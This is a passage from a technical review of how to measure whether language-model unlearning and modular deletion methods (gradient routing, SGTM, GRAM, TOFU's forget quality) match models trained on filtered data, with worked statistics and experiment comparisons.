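and that training ends at s = 10,000. Since 10,000^(0.25) = 10, the final loss is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. For a model with a loss of 2.6, solving 2.6 = 1.5 + 10 · s^(−0.25) gives s^(0.25) = 10/1.1 = 9.09, so s is about 6,830 and the compute ratio is 0.68. A model with a loss of 2.7 has a ratio of 0.48. One with a loss of 2.4, better than the baseline, has a ratio of 1.52.

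The ratio depends on the shape of the curve as well as on the losses. If the baseline on another topic follows 2.3 + 2 · s^(−0.25), it also ends at a loss of 2.5, but a loss of 2.6 corresponds to about 1,980 steps and a ratio of 0.20. The ratio is this low because the baseline improved so slowly late in training that it was only 0.1 worse at a much earlier step. A small error in the loss also causes a proportionally larger error in the ratio. On the original virology curve, a loss of 2.51 instead of 2.50 lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.96.

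The constant 1.5 in the example is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. Roland and colleagues leave out the floor and fit

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α),

where A, s₀ and α are numbers chosen separately for each topic. This curve has an inverse for every positive loss, whereas the curve with a floor could not convert a loss of 1.5 or less. They record the baseline's loss about a hundred times during training and fit the logarithm of the curve to the logarithm of those losses. The measurements from all baseline seeds go into one fit, because separate fits would add noise of their own.

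They calculate the denominator by passing the baseline's final loss through the fitted curve, instead of using the actual number of steps, so that a systematic error in the fit affects both parts of the ratio and cancels. The error cancels fully only if the fit is off by the same proportion at the baseline's final loss and the tested model's loss. That is less certain for a removed topic, where the two losses may be far apart.

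A new model trained with 68 percent of the computation would normally finish with a lower loss than a model with a ratio of 0.68, because training programs usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. The longer run used for comparison has not yet reached that stage at the same step.

### TOFU's forget quality

Most research on removing data from finished language models uses a different measure, which comes with a statistical test. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a model on all 4,000 pairs, and a removal method must then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The authors are fictional, so the model could not have learned the answers from its original training text. The reference model is fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. This takes much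 less computation than training a filtered model from scratch, but it only tests whether a method can remove facts learned in fine-tuning, not a topic learned throughout training.

For each question q about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio:

R = [average over wrong answers â of P(â | q)^(1/|â|)] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|).

Here ã is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and |ã| is its length in tokens. The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact wording in the data. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. The five wrong answers keep the form of the paraphrase but change the fact, for example by replacing historical fiction with romance as an author's genre. If a model gives the paraphrase a probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong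 answers 0.3 on average, R is 0.5. R is near 1 when the model gives the paraphrase and the wrong answers similar probabilities.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of the model under test with those of the reference. For every value x, it takes the share of questions on which each model's ratio is at most x. The test statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares. The forget quality is the test's p-value, which is the probability of a D at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. By the usual convention, a value below 0.05 counts as a detectable difference. *TULIP* (2026) still reports forget quality for TOFU and for a second data set about invented contracts. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) gives its base-10 logarithm instead.

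Forget quality uses probabilities, so it can detect knowledge that a model still has but doesn't output. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to refuse any question about a forgotten author. The p-value was 0.003 for 2 forgotten authors and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 10, so the test correctly distinguished this model from the reference.

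### What a high p-value leaves open

A low p-value is evidence of a difference, but a high one only means that the test did not detect any. With few questions, it will miss even large differences. TOFU's three forget sets contain 40, 200 and 400 questions. The table applies the standard large-sample formula to the same observed D of 0.15 in each case:

| Questions | p-value when D = 0.15 | Smallest D that gives p below 0.05 |
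|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

With 40 questions, the two distributions can be almost 30 percentage points apart at their widest and still pass. *TULIP* applies the test to the 20 questions about a single contract, where D must exceed 0.4 for the test to reject. Turani and colleagues' own method, GUARD-IT, alters a model's activations while it answers. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, GUARD-IT had a p-value of 0.77 with 2 authors to forget and 0.0014 with 10. Turani and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the harder task and partly to the test's greater power with a sample five times as large. Asking fewer questions can therefore produce a high forget quality.

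Even a pass with many questions is evidence only about the truth ratio. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi, which differ in design, on the same authors. Comparing the two models' truth ratios on questions about those authors gave a p-value of 0.90, which Maini and colleagues take as confirmation that models trained on the same data have similar truth ratios. Yet the two do not behave alike. After fine-tuning on all 200 authors, Llama's answers overlapped with the correct ones at 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Phi's at 0.87. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* finds that forget quality also changes considerably depending on which reference answers one scores, the originals or the paraphrases.

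A broken model can also pass the test. Turani and colleagues applied PDU, a method that edits the weights of a finished model, to a model with 3 billion parameters, and the edited model passed with a p-value of 0.58. Its answers had largely collapsed into incoherent text, and a classifier that detects gibberish scored them at 0.42, compared with 0.84 for GUARD-IT. The truth ratio cannot distinguish a damaged model from one that never learned about the author, probably because both give right and wrong answers similar probabilities.

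Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) tested the p-value itself in *CLEAR*, which adds portraits to TOFU's fictitious authors. They trained ten models on 10 percent, 20 percent and so on up to all of their data, and compared each with the model trained on everything. A good measure should rise steadily as the share of data grows. The p-value was the same at 10 and 20 percent, and it did not rise consistently between 60 and 80 percent. They trained only one model for each share, so seed noise may explain some of the irregularity.

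Dontsov and colleagues replaced the p-value with the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of truth ratios. This distance is the square root of ½·KL(p‖m) + ½·KL(q‖m), where p and q are the two distributions and m is their average. They subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. The new measure behaved more regularly in their test, and it does not shrink merely because more questions are added. Its scale is misleading, though, because the model before any removal already scored 0.85 in their main experiment and 0.97 with a different model, where the reference scores 1.00. A reader who did not know the untouched model's score would take 0.97 to mean near-perfect removal.

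### Comparing many models from each procedure

All these comparisons take one model from each procedure. Using more questions makes the comparison of those two models more precise, but does not show how much either would change with another seed. With enough questions, even two filtered models trained with different seeds would fail the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against each other. Maini and colleagues chose the truth ratio partly because plain probabilities vary between two reference models trained with different seeds. The truth ratio reduces this problem, but does not show how much results still depend on the seed.

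The NeurIPS 2023 unlearning competition, which drew nearly 1,200 teams, instead compared many models that had undergone removal with many retrained models. Its guidelines called for more than 500 copies, according to Maini and colleagues. The organisers compared the models' outputs for each example in the forget set using membership inference attacks. These attacks are normally used to infer from a model's output whether an example was in its training data, but here they were used to infer which of the two procedures had produced the model.

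The (ε, δ) definition explains how the success of such an attack becomes a measurement. Suppose the attack labels a model "removed" when its loss on a certain example exceeds a threshold. The definition requires that

share of removal models labelled "removed" ≤ e^ε · share of retrained models labelled "removed" + δ.

If the attack labels 60 percent of the removal models this way and only 20 percent of the retrained ones, then with δ = 0 the value of ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1. An attack can only give a lower limit on the difference, because a stronger attack could show that ε is higher. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the two sets of models match.

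The choice of attack can change a test's result substantially. Dontsov and colleagues trained 256 small image classifiers to recognise their invented authors and tried two attacks on several removal methods. Against a method called Twins, an attack that used the same rule for all examples scored 0.54, where 0.50 is chance, while an attack that modelled each example separately scored 0.73.

Several hundred runs are impractical for large language models, and a handful cannot replace them. With three models from each procedure, an attack may find that all three losses from one procedure are higher than all three from the other, but this happens by chance one time in ten even if the procedures are identical. The competition's report, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, found that the ranking of the leading methods stayed stable under several variations of the evaluation, and suggests that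 versions that need less computation may be possible. However, a ranking can be correct even if every method fails to match retraining, so ranking methods is easier than showing that one of them matches it.

### Knowing less than the filtered model

If the aim is to match the filtered model, loss on the topic can be too high as well as too low, though much of the research on removal treats a higher loss as better. On the news articles in the MUSE benchmark, a retrained model that had not seen the removed articles still scored 33.1 on questions about their content, presumably because it could infer some answers from other text. GUARD-IT scored 0.7, and anyone checking only for remaining knowledge would miss this mismatch. It matched the retrained model closely in verbatim recall of the articles (19.9 against 20.8) and in general usefulness (55.3 against 55.0). On MUSE's collection of books,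 Turani and colleagues report that every gradient-based method reduced both recall and knowledge to zero. Those models also lost general ability, scoring at most 52.7, compared with 74.5 after retraining.

Unusual ignorance can also reveal what a developer removed. Turani and colleagues tested GUARD-IT with five membership inference attacks. They measured each attack by the probability that it ranks a forgotten example above one the model never saw, so 0.5 is chance. Before removal, all five succeeded almost every time. Afterwards, four of them scored about 0.25. A score this far below chance doesn't protect the removed data, because an attacker can reverse the rule, look for examples the model finds unusually difficult, and succeed with a probability of about 0.75. Deleting a module could create the same problem if it leaves the core worse at virology than a model that never read a virology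 paper.

A developer concerned only with misuse could reasonably use a one-sided test to show that the model with the module deleted does not outperform the filtered model on the removed topic by more than some margin. This is a narrower claim than equivalence because it does not rule out the model performing much worse.

### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two procedures differ by at least a margin m, whereas an ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that they are the same. Concluding that the procedures are equivalent therefore requires evidence that they differ by less than m. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests on the average gap between the procedures, one to show that the gap is above −m and the other to show that it is below m. With each test at the 5 percent level, both succeed exactly when the 90 percent confidence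 interval for the gap lies entirely between −m and m.

Suppose the margin is 0.02 in loss, the losses of runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.01 in each procedure, and the observed average gap is 0.005:

| Runs of each procedure | 90% interval for the gap | Equivalent within 0.02? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.012 to 0.022 | Not shown |
| 5 | −0.007 to 0.017 | Yes |

An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either case, so relying on it would mean accepting a result that the smaller experiment had not established. One run of each procedure is not enough to calculate an interval, even with millions of test tokens, because the seed noise comes from the training runs.

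Roland and colleagues report 90 percent intervals for their smaller models. Each interval is for the average of one method over three seeds, and with so few seeds it extends 1.7 standard deviations to either side of that average. The intervals leave out the uncertainty in the baseline used as the unit of the compute ratio. An equivalence test would need an interval for the difference between GRAM and filtering, which includes the seed noise of both.

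Researchers need to fix the equivalence margin before they see the results, or they can always choose one wide enough for the models to pass. The margin should be small compared with what the topic's training data contributed. If virology papers lower the baseline's loss by 0.40, a margin of 0.04 allows a discrepancy of one tenth of that reduction. The all-data baseline should fail the same test, because otherwise there was too little to remove. A margin smaller than the variation between random seeds is impractical, because establishing equivalence that precisely takes very many runs.

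KL divergence and other distances are never negative, and the distance between two filtered models with different seeds is not zero. The average distance between filtered models and models after deletion should therefore be compared with the average distance among filtered models. Five runs of each procedure give 25 pairs with one model of each kind and 10 pairs of filtered models. These 35 distances are not independent because each model appears in many pairs, so the confidence interval has to come from resampling whole runs rather than individual pairs.

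A claim of exact deletion can be tested with much less compute. The core's weights should equal those of a filtered run matched step for step, apart from rounding, so one run of each is enough to find a violation.

For inexact methods, the two procedures should also have equal computation. Roland and colleagues estimate computation as tokens multiplied by the parameters in use. With L for the number of tokens and P for the number of parameters, they multiply GRAM's training length by

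λ = L_baseline · P_baseline / [L_core · P_core + L_module · (P_core + P_module)].

The formula counts core batches as if they ran only the core. In the main experiments on real text, about a fifth of them also ran a module, which adds roughly 1 percent to the computation.

Equal size is harder to define because deleting a module makes the model smaller. In the story experiments, the core and one module together had as many hidden units as the filtered model, so the core was 9 percent narrower than the filtered model once every module was off. In the experiments on real text, the core alone was as wide as the filtered model, and the modules were additional. This arrangement is better for testing deletion because the core alone has to match the filtered model.

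Minor training details can affect a result as much as the removal method does. Roland and colleagues trained two ordinary models with 200 million parameters on all the data. The models differed only in how the program combined small batches into one optimiser step. Relative to one, the other had a compute ratio of 0.95 on core text but only 0.76 on the four specialist topics. The comparison used one seed, so seed noise may explain part of the difference.

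## Experiments on synthetic stories

Comparing deletion with filtering requires several filtered models, each trained from scratch, and a reliable label on every training example. Both are easiest to get with short children's stories generated by a language model. The stories use a small vocabulary, so a network with a few tens of millions of parameters can learn to write them, which makes it practical to repeat each run with new seeds. If training compute is estimated as parameters times tokens, training a 26-million-parameter model on 2 million such stories takes about a thousandth of the compute that Roland and colleagues used to train their 800-million-parameter model on real text.

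The labels are exact because the researchers produced the texts or sorted them by a fixed rule, but they don't always match the topic exactly. For example, a rule that selects every story containing the word "tree" leaves a story about an oak in the retain set if the story never uses that word. Dividing stories by language is much cleaner because each story is either in Spanish or not.

### Three experiments with correct labels

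Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on stories based on TinyStories, a public collection of machine-written children's stories. Their forget set was every story containing the word "tree", "forest" or "woodland", singular or plural. They trained on 400,000 stories, deleted the added hidden units, and then fine-tuned on 64 stories from outside the forget set to repair the damage. For comparison, they trained a "pure" model without any updates from forget-set stories. They report averages over 60 runs.

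SGTM was also tested on TinyStories. The language model Claude 3 Haiku translated the whole collection into Spanish, and the aim was to remove Spanish from a bilingual model. The English stories came to 466 million tokens and the Spanish ones to 718 million, because the tokenizer had learned mainly from English text and splits Spanish words into more pieces. The forget set was therefore about 61 percent of the training data, a far larger share than any dangerous subject would be. The filtered model trained once on the English stories alone, so it saw the same English text as the SGTM model with less than half the computation.

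Roland and colleagues trained GRAM on SimpleStories, in which each of about 2 million stories carries one of 48 topic labels. They chose the first four topics alphabetically to separate: "A Deadline or Time Limit", "Alien Encounters", "Bygone Eras" and "Cultural Traditions". The other 44 topics formed the core data. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on core stories alone and four on core stories plus a single topic. Using three seeds required fifteen filtered runs and three GRAM runs.

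| | Tree stories | Spanish | Story topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Gradient routing | SGTM | GRAM |
| Parameters | 28 million | 64 million | 26 million |
| Forget set, share of data | 21% of the stories | 61% of the tokens | Four topics, about 8% of the stories |
| Module | Hidden units added to chosen layers | 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each of 12 blocks | 192 hidden units per topic in each of 8 blocks |
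| Reference | "Pure" model | English-only model | Five filtered models |

The dimensions given in *Beyond Data Filtering* imply that the Spanish module has about 1.2 million weights, slightly under 2 percent of the model. Each GRAM module has 1.6 million, about 6 percent of the total. After deletion, SGTM's core has 3 percent fewer hidden units than its reference and GRAM's core has 9 percent fewer, so GRAM is at a greater disadvantage.

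### Trees and Spanish

With gradient routing, the loss on tree stories was 1.91 after deletion and repair, compared with 1.47 for the all-data baseline. The model gave the actual next token a typical probability of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the baseline. To check that the routing caused this, Cloud and colleagues trained a control model with the same extra units but ordinary gradients. Deleting those units had a negligible effect, so the rise in loss does not come merely from making the network smaller.

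The outcome varied a good deal between runs. The reported errors are 0.05 for the model after deletion and 0.02 for the baseline. If these are 95 percent intervals for the mean of 60 runs, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.2 after deletion and 0.08 in the baseline. A single run could then have had a loss on tree stories anywhere from about 1.5, barely above the baseline's average, to 2.3. With only one or two seeds, the method might have appeared to work well or hardly at all.

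A loss well above the baseline's is evidence of removal, but does not show that the result matches filtering. The main test of that match was relearning, in which the model after deletion was almost as hard to retrain on tree stories as the pure model. The repaired model matched the baseline less closely on the other stories, where its loss was still 0.08 higher.

In the Spanish experiment, the reference is about as bad at the removed topic as a filtered model can be. It was trained only on English stories, so it can predict some names and punctuation in a Spanish one, but little else. When SGTM's developers calibrated the losses with a logit bias, they gave English loss a hundred times the weight of Spanish loss so that the calibration could not improve the Spanish predictions by making the English ones worse.

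For a run in which 1 percent of the Spanish text was missing its label, *Beyond Data Filtering* describes SGTM's final Spanish loss as almost equivalent to that of perfect filtering. The missing labels should make removal slightly harder. Filtering was at least as good as SGTM when every Spanish story was labelled, and SGTM removed more Spanish only when labels were missing. The developers neither expected nor intended SGTM to beat a perfect filter, since they wanted a model that behaves as if it had never read the text.

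The two methods differed in how well they preserved English. SGTM's English loss was higher than the filtered model's, even though both models had trained on the same English stories. In separate runs, the developers varied the share of Spanish text labelled correctly and the share of English text wrongly labelled as Spanish. SGTM's disadvantage in English was greatest when the labels were nearly perfect. Filtering discards English stories wrongly labelled as Spanish, so these errors reduce its advantage.

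SGTM still did better than the older form of gradient routing, with lower English loss and higher Spanish loss at every level of labelling tested. But the developers present these results as curves, without tabulated losses or intervals, and "almost equivalent" is a judgement about those curves rather than the result of a test with a margin.

### GRAM and five filtered models

Roland and colleagues report averages and errors for the story topics, which allows a closer comparison. The scores are compute ratios, so a score of 1 means the model is as good as the all-data baseline. Each average covers five versions of a model, one with no separated topic and four with one separated topic each.

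The table also includes LoRA on a frozen core, fine-tuned copies and MaxEnt. The fine-tuned copies are complete copies of the core-only model, each trained for one topic in place of an adapter. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions over many tokens on the forget set. The last column, which is not in the original table, divides the score on forgotten topics by the score on core stories.

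| Method | Core stories | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten ÷ core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.961 ± 0.015 | 0.962 ± 0.024 | 0.780 ± 0.009 | 0.81 |
| GRAM | 0.938 ± 0.029 | 0.952 ± 0.030 | 0.766 ± 0.017 | 0.82 |
| LoRA on a frozen core | 0.841 ± 0.023 | 0.928 ± 0.033 | 0.692 ± 0.021 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuned copies | 0.874 ± 0.013 | 1.029 ± 0.011 | 0.722 ± 0.007 | 0.83 |
| MaxEnt | 0.961 ± 0.066 | 0.934 ± 0.078 | 0.840 ± 0.061 | 0.87 |
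| DEMix | 0.248 ± 0.030 | 0.183 ± 0.085 | 0.257 ± 0.031 | 1.04 |

GRAM comes closest to filtering on both forgotten and retained topics. It is slightly lower than filtering on all three kinds of story, which suggests a slightly weaker model overall rather than more thorough removal. The last column divides the compute ratio on forgotten topics by the ratio on core stories, and there GRAM and filtering are about equal, which supports this reading. The division is only a crude correction, because general weakness may not lower every compute ratio in the same proportion.

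With its adapters off, LoRA on a frozen core scores 0.088 below filtering on forgotten topics and 0.120 below on core stories, because the adapters had used part of the computing budget. Such comparisons can therefore mislead, since deletion can be exact and still fail to match a reference trained for longer. The ratio in the last column is again close to filtering's.

DEMix has the lowest score in the table on forgotten topics, 0.257, because it failed to learn the stories in general. It did just as badly on core stories (0.248) and even worse on the topics it was supposed to keep (0.183). Its low score on forgotten topics is therefore not evidence of better removal, and it is far below the 0.780 that the filtered models reached on the same topics.

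Roland and colleagues attribute DEMix's low scores to the lack of a shared feed-forward network, which leaves each expert to learn basic English from its own share of the data. A topic's expert sees only about 2 percent of the stories, so this explains the scores on retained topics well. It explains the score on core stories less well, because the core expert trained on about 92 percent of the data. In two published samples, the core expert writes about as coherently as the other models, while the topic experts make elementary mistakes. Part of the low core score may come from the averaging. DEMix can run only one expert at a time, and if the researchers used a topic's expert to score core stories in the versions that keep a topic, four of the five scores in the average would be lower. The low core score is therefore weak evidence about how well the core expert itself would match a filtered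 model.

### An equivalence test on the GRAM results

Whether GRAM's scores are close enough to filtering's depends on the margin. Suppose a difference of less than 0.05 in compute ratio counts as equivalent. Filtering lowered the score on forgotten topics by 0.22 from the baseline's 1.00, so this margin is a little under a quarter of that drop. The baseline would clearly fail the test, as it should.

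The calculation treats the printed errors as half-widths of 90 percent intervals. For two independent averages, one combines these by adding their squares and taking the root (adding "in quadrature"). On forgotten topics this gives

difference = 0.766 − 0.780 = −0.014

half-width = √(0.017² + 0.009²) = 0.019,

and so an interval from −0.033 to +0.005. The same steps for the other two columns give:

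| Stories | GRAM minus filtering | 90% interval | Within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten topics | −0.014 | −0.033 to +0.005 | Yes |
| Retained topics | −0.010 | −0.048 to +0.028 | Yes, barely |
| Core stories | −0.023 | −0.056 to +0.010 | Not shown |

GRAM therefore passes the test on the topics it is meant to remove. On core stories, the interval includes a performance loss slightly larger than the margin, but it also includes zero, so the result does not prove that the two methods differ by that much.

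All of these results are rough because each printed interval rests on only three averages, one per seed, and three values give a poor estimate of the spread between seeds, which makes the intervals wide. Adding the half-widths in quadrature keeps all of that extra width, although the comparison uses six averages, three for each method. Welch's method, a standard way to compare two averages with unequal spreads, gives a narrower interval for core stories, from −0.049 to +0.003, which is just inside the margin. The result is not settled, because it changes with the choice of formula, and a few more seeds would help more than a better formula.

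The margin matters as much, because with a margin of 0.022, a tenth of what filtering removed, GRAM would fail to show equivalence in all three rows. The value of 0.05 is only an illustration, chosen after the results were published.

MaxEnt and filtering have the same average core score to three decimals, 0.961, but MaxEnt's runs varied so much that the interval for the difference extends from −0.068 to +0.068, so the test cannot establish equivalence. GRAM has a lower average but comes closer to passing.

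### Differences inside the averages

The forgotten-topic score combines four topics with quite different results. In the version that keeps "Alien Encounters", both GRAM and filtering scored 0.99 on alien stories. On the forgotten "A Deadline or Time Limit", GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. This gap of 0.04 is nearly three times the average of 0.014, so the other forgotten topics must on the whole have matched more closely or differed in the opposite direction. Establishing equivalence on each topic would require a separate test for each, and with three seeds the 0.04 gap could still be due to chance.

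Filtering scores 0.65 on deadlines, well below its average of 0.78 across the four topics. Other stories evidently teach a model less about deadlines than about the remaining three topics. A developer who read only the average would overestimate how much the filtered model can still predict about deadlines, the topic where filtering removed the most.

In the tree experiment, gradient routing applied only to selected tokens in each tree story. Cloud and colleagues suspected that this would set up an "internal tug of war", in which the original units learn to make the selected tokens less likely and the added units learn to make them more likely. Deleting the added units would then leave a model that avoids certain words, and its high loss on tree stories would be weak evidence of what else it had forgotten.

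In preliminary measurements, the model after deletion had a lower average loss on the selected tokens than the pure model, which had never trained on a tree story, and a higher average loss on the rest of the tree stories. So avoidance of a few words does not explain the high loss, and the effect of deletion spread well beyond the tokens that the researchers had routed. However, the two models do not match on either group of tokens, and the differences partly cancel when the loss is averaged over whole stories.

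Roland and colleagues also compared text generated by the same models. They gave each model the opening of an alien story, in which a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. The all-data baseline continued with a spaceship and a green alien. The model trained without alien stories produced a little robot that jumps out when Samuel rubs a broom, and GRAM with the alien module deleted produced tiny robots working in the fields. With the module on, GRAM produced a small glowing alien. A second opening, about a boy with ten minutes left before a fireworks display, gave similar results. The baseline continued the time pressure, while the filtered model wrote about baking snow cookies and GRAM without the deadline module wrote about friends watching from the grass.

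The resemblance is striking, but it rests on one random continuation for each model version and opening. The same model could write about an alien on the next attempt. Generating thousands of continuations from each model and counting how often aliens appear would measure the resemblance, and would take little compute with models this small.

### From four modules to twenty

The real corpora used with GRAM have only four separated subjects, so Roland and colleagues used the synthetic stories to test whether the method can handle more. They trained models with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 topic modules, adding topics in alphabetical order so that each larger set contained the smaller ones. Every model received the same total amount of training, with 80 percent of tokens from core stories and 20 percent from the separated topics. At most one module ran at a time, which kept the computation per step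 constant.

As the number of topics grew, the core score stayed at about 0.88 and the score on retained topics stayed between 0.89 and 0.91. The score on forgotten topics rose modestly, within a range of 0.65 to 0.74. Adding modules therefore did not visibly harm the core or erase the difference between keeping a topic and deleting it.

Roland and colleagues attribute the rise on forgotten topics to the fixed 20 percent share, which leaves each module less text on its own topic as the number of topics grows. But the change in the mixture may also have affected the baseline. If the 48 topics are of similar size, four of them make up about 8 percent of the stories, so reaching 20 percent means using each story about 2.4 times. Twenty topics make up about 42 percent, so only about half of their stories are used. An all-data baseline trained on every alien story more than twice will learn more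 about aliens, and any model without that training, filtered or modular, will fall further behind it.

Training filtered models at each setting would show which of the two explanations is right. If their scores on forgotten topics rose as much as GRAM's, the cause would be the data mixture. If their scores stayed flat, the cause would be that GRAM's modules were isolating their topics less well. The published series includes only GRAM's scores. Training a core-only model and one model per topic at each of the five settings would take 65 runs per seed, or 195 for three seeds.

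## Experiments on real text and with larger models

Real documents are harder to sort by topic than machine-written stories. An encyclopaedia article on vaccines belongs to both biology and medicine, so a developer who wants to leave out biology must first decide whether such articles count. Specialist subjects are also rare in ordinary text, so there may be little for either method to remove.

### Virology without a filtered reference

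Cloud and colleagues ran an early test on real text without a filtered model for comparison. They deleted the virology units from their 0.7-billion-parameter model and repaired it with 32 steps of fine-tuning on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They then trained it for 20 steps on two virology examples, to recover anything the deletion had only hidden, and recorded the lowest loss. The virology text came from WMDP, a benchmark for hazardous knowledge.

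Deletion raised the model's loss by 0.182 on the virology text, from 2.596 to 2.778, and by 0.032 on general web text. The typical probability of the correct next token therefore fell by 17 percent on the virology text and by 3 percent on the web text. With the 20 routed tokens excluded, the virology increase was still 0.171, so the model had not merely learned to avoid those tokens.

Deletion therefore affected virology much more than other text, but this doesn't show that it matches filtering. If a model trained without the virology text had a loss 0.1 above the original's, the 0.182 rise from deletion would be too large. If its loss were 0.5 higher, deletion would have left most of the knowledge in place.

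### Biology on Wikipedia

SGTM's developers also trained models on filtered data for comparison. The models had 254 million parameters, and the data was 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classifier scores articles on 64 topics, and the developers labelled each article with its highest-scoring topic. The forget set was every article labelled as biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens.

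Their weak filter leaves out only these biology articles. Their strict filter also leaves out medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the subjects most likely to contain more biology. They held back 5,000 articles from each topic for testing and averaged the losses over three runs.

At any given loss on general articles, the SGTM model had a higher loss on biology after deletion than either filtered model. The same was true when the developers compared models with equal losses on medicine, chemistry and earth science. They found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with "Military and Warfare" as the topic to remove and history, biography and transportation as its neighbours.

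The developers converted final losses into amounts of computation by training ordinary models of four sizes, from 34 to 254 million parameters, and fitting a curve of loss against computation. The compute penalty is the share of the baseline's computation that an ordinary model could skip and still match the tested model's loss. The compute ratio is measured during a single training run, while the penalty comes from a curve fitted only to finished models, so the two aren't directly comparable.

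| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5% |

*Beyond Data Filtering* gives SGTM's penalty on general articles as 5 percent in some places and 6 percent in others. The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the baseline. The developers attribute this to the extra general text that replaced the missing articles, but with the weak filter, the replacement adds only about 4 percent more text on other subjects. The 10 percent gain with that filter suggests that something else contributed, perhaps noise between runs or capacity that the model no longer used for biology.

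### Which filtered model is the right reference

SGTM matches neither filtered model. After weak filtering, a model predicts biology as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 percent of the computation, compared with roughly 1 percent after SGTM's deletion. The 1 percent estimate is rough because it requires extending the curve below the smallest of the four fitted models, which used about 1.8 percent of the largest one's computation. Even so, SGTM clearly reduces biology performance more than weak filtering does. On the neighbouring subjects, SGTM's penalty is 38 percent and the weak filter's is 7 percent, a difference too large to count as a match under any sensible margin.

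The developers see the overshoot as a strength. Medicine articles contain some biology, and a weakly filtered model learns it. SGTM also trains on those articles, but if the module absorbs their biology, deleting the module removes that biology and leaves the rest of the medicine. This would explain why SGTM's loss on the neighbouring subjects falls between those of the two filtered models. Alternatively, the deletion may have damaged the model. The module was active for 90 percent of the non-biology text in training, so SGTM's core may have come to rely on it for medicine and chemistry in general. Comparing SGTM's loss with the weakly filtered model's on each token of the medicine articles would help to decide between the explanations, because absorption should raise the loss mainly on biological terms and damage should raise it more widely.

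The right reference depends on what the developer wants to remove. If the aim is to undo the effect of the articles labelled as biology, it is the weakly filtered model, and SGTM removes too much. If the aim is to remove biology wherever it occurs, the weakly filtered model retains too much of it, but the strictly filtered model has also lost the chemistry and medicine that have little to do with biology. The ideal reference would be trained on the medicine articles with only their biological passages cut out, which would require labels much finer than one per article.

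Widening the filter was also a poor bargain here. It raised the penalty on biology by one percentage point and the penalty on the neighbouring subjects by 60. (A point means more near 100 percent than elsewhere, because going from 95 to 96 reduces the equivalent computation by a fifth.)

The older form of gradient routing came closer to the weakly filtered model when the two were compared at equal loss on general articles, where they had similar losses on biology. By the end of training, however, gradient routing had only reached the losses that the weakly filtered model had after 20 percent of its run. The match is therefore fair if the models are compared at equal general loss, but clearly fails if they are compared at the end of training.

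Some topics may have no good boundary. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon. In the blog post that accompanied the GRAM paper, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues call such capabilities entangled, and say that even filtering may then remove too much useful knowledge to be worthwhile.

### Four specialist subjects at 800 million parameters

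In the GRAM experiments on real text, Roland and colleagues drew the boundaries by source, so they did not have to classify individual documents.

| Text | Source | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Core: web pages | FineWeb-Edu | 13.4 billion |
| Core: code other than Lisp | The Stack | 2.4 billion |
| Core: general scientific papers | arXiv | 160 million |
| Virology | Europe PMC | 40 million |
| Cybersecurity | arXiv | 40 million |
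| Nuclear physics | arXiv and OSTI, a US Department of Energy repository | 40 million |
| Lisp code | The Stack | 40 million |

Lisp, a fairly rare programming language, stands in for a company's private code. The researchers put general papers in the core so that every model would learn what a scientific paper looks like. Otherwise, a model trained on virology papers might predict them better only because it had learned their headings, citations and formulas.

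Labelling by source leaves any web page about viruses in the core. Filtering therefore removes a set of virology papers but not all text about virology, so the experiment tests what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. This is less of a problem for Lisp, because Lisp programs are easy to recognise.

The researchers trained each 800-million-parameter model with three seeds. In every block, GRAM's core had 6,400 hidden units and each of its four modules had 640. As in the story experiments, one GRAM run had to reproduce five filtered models, and the comparison also included fine-tuned copies and LoRA on a frozen core.

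The filtered models averaged a compute ratio of 0.99 on core text. Roland and colleagues describe GRAM and LoRA as roughly equal to filtering on core text, kept subjects and removed subjects, and they describe the fine-tuned copies as similar. With its virology module on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology papers, and LoRA scored about 0.95. The researchers also multiplied a module's output by numbers between 0 and 1. The score on the module's subject rose steadily with the multiplier, while the score on core text stayed at about 1.

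"Roughly equal" describes the averages, without a margin fixed in advance. In the blog post, Roland and colleagues say more specifically that GRAM and LoRA removed subjects nearly as well as filtering and did better than filtering on the subjects they kept. The higher scores on kept subjects still differ from the filtered model's, though most developers would welcome them.

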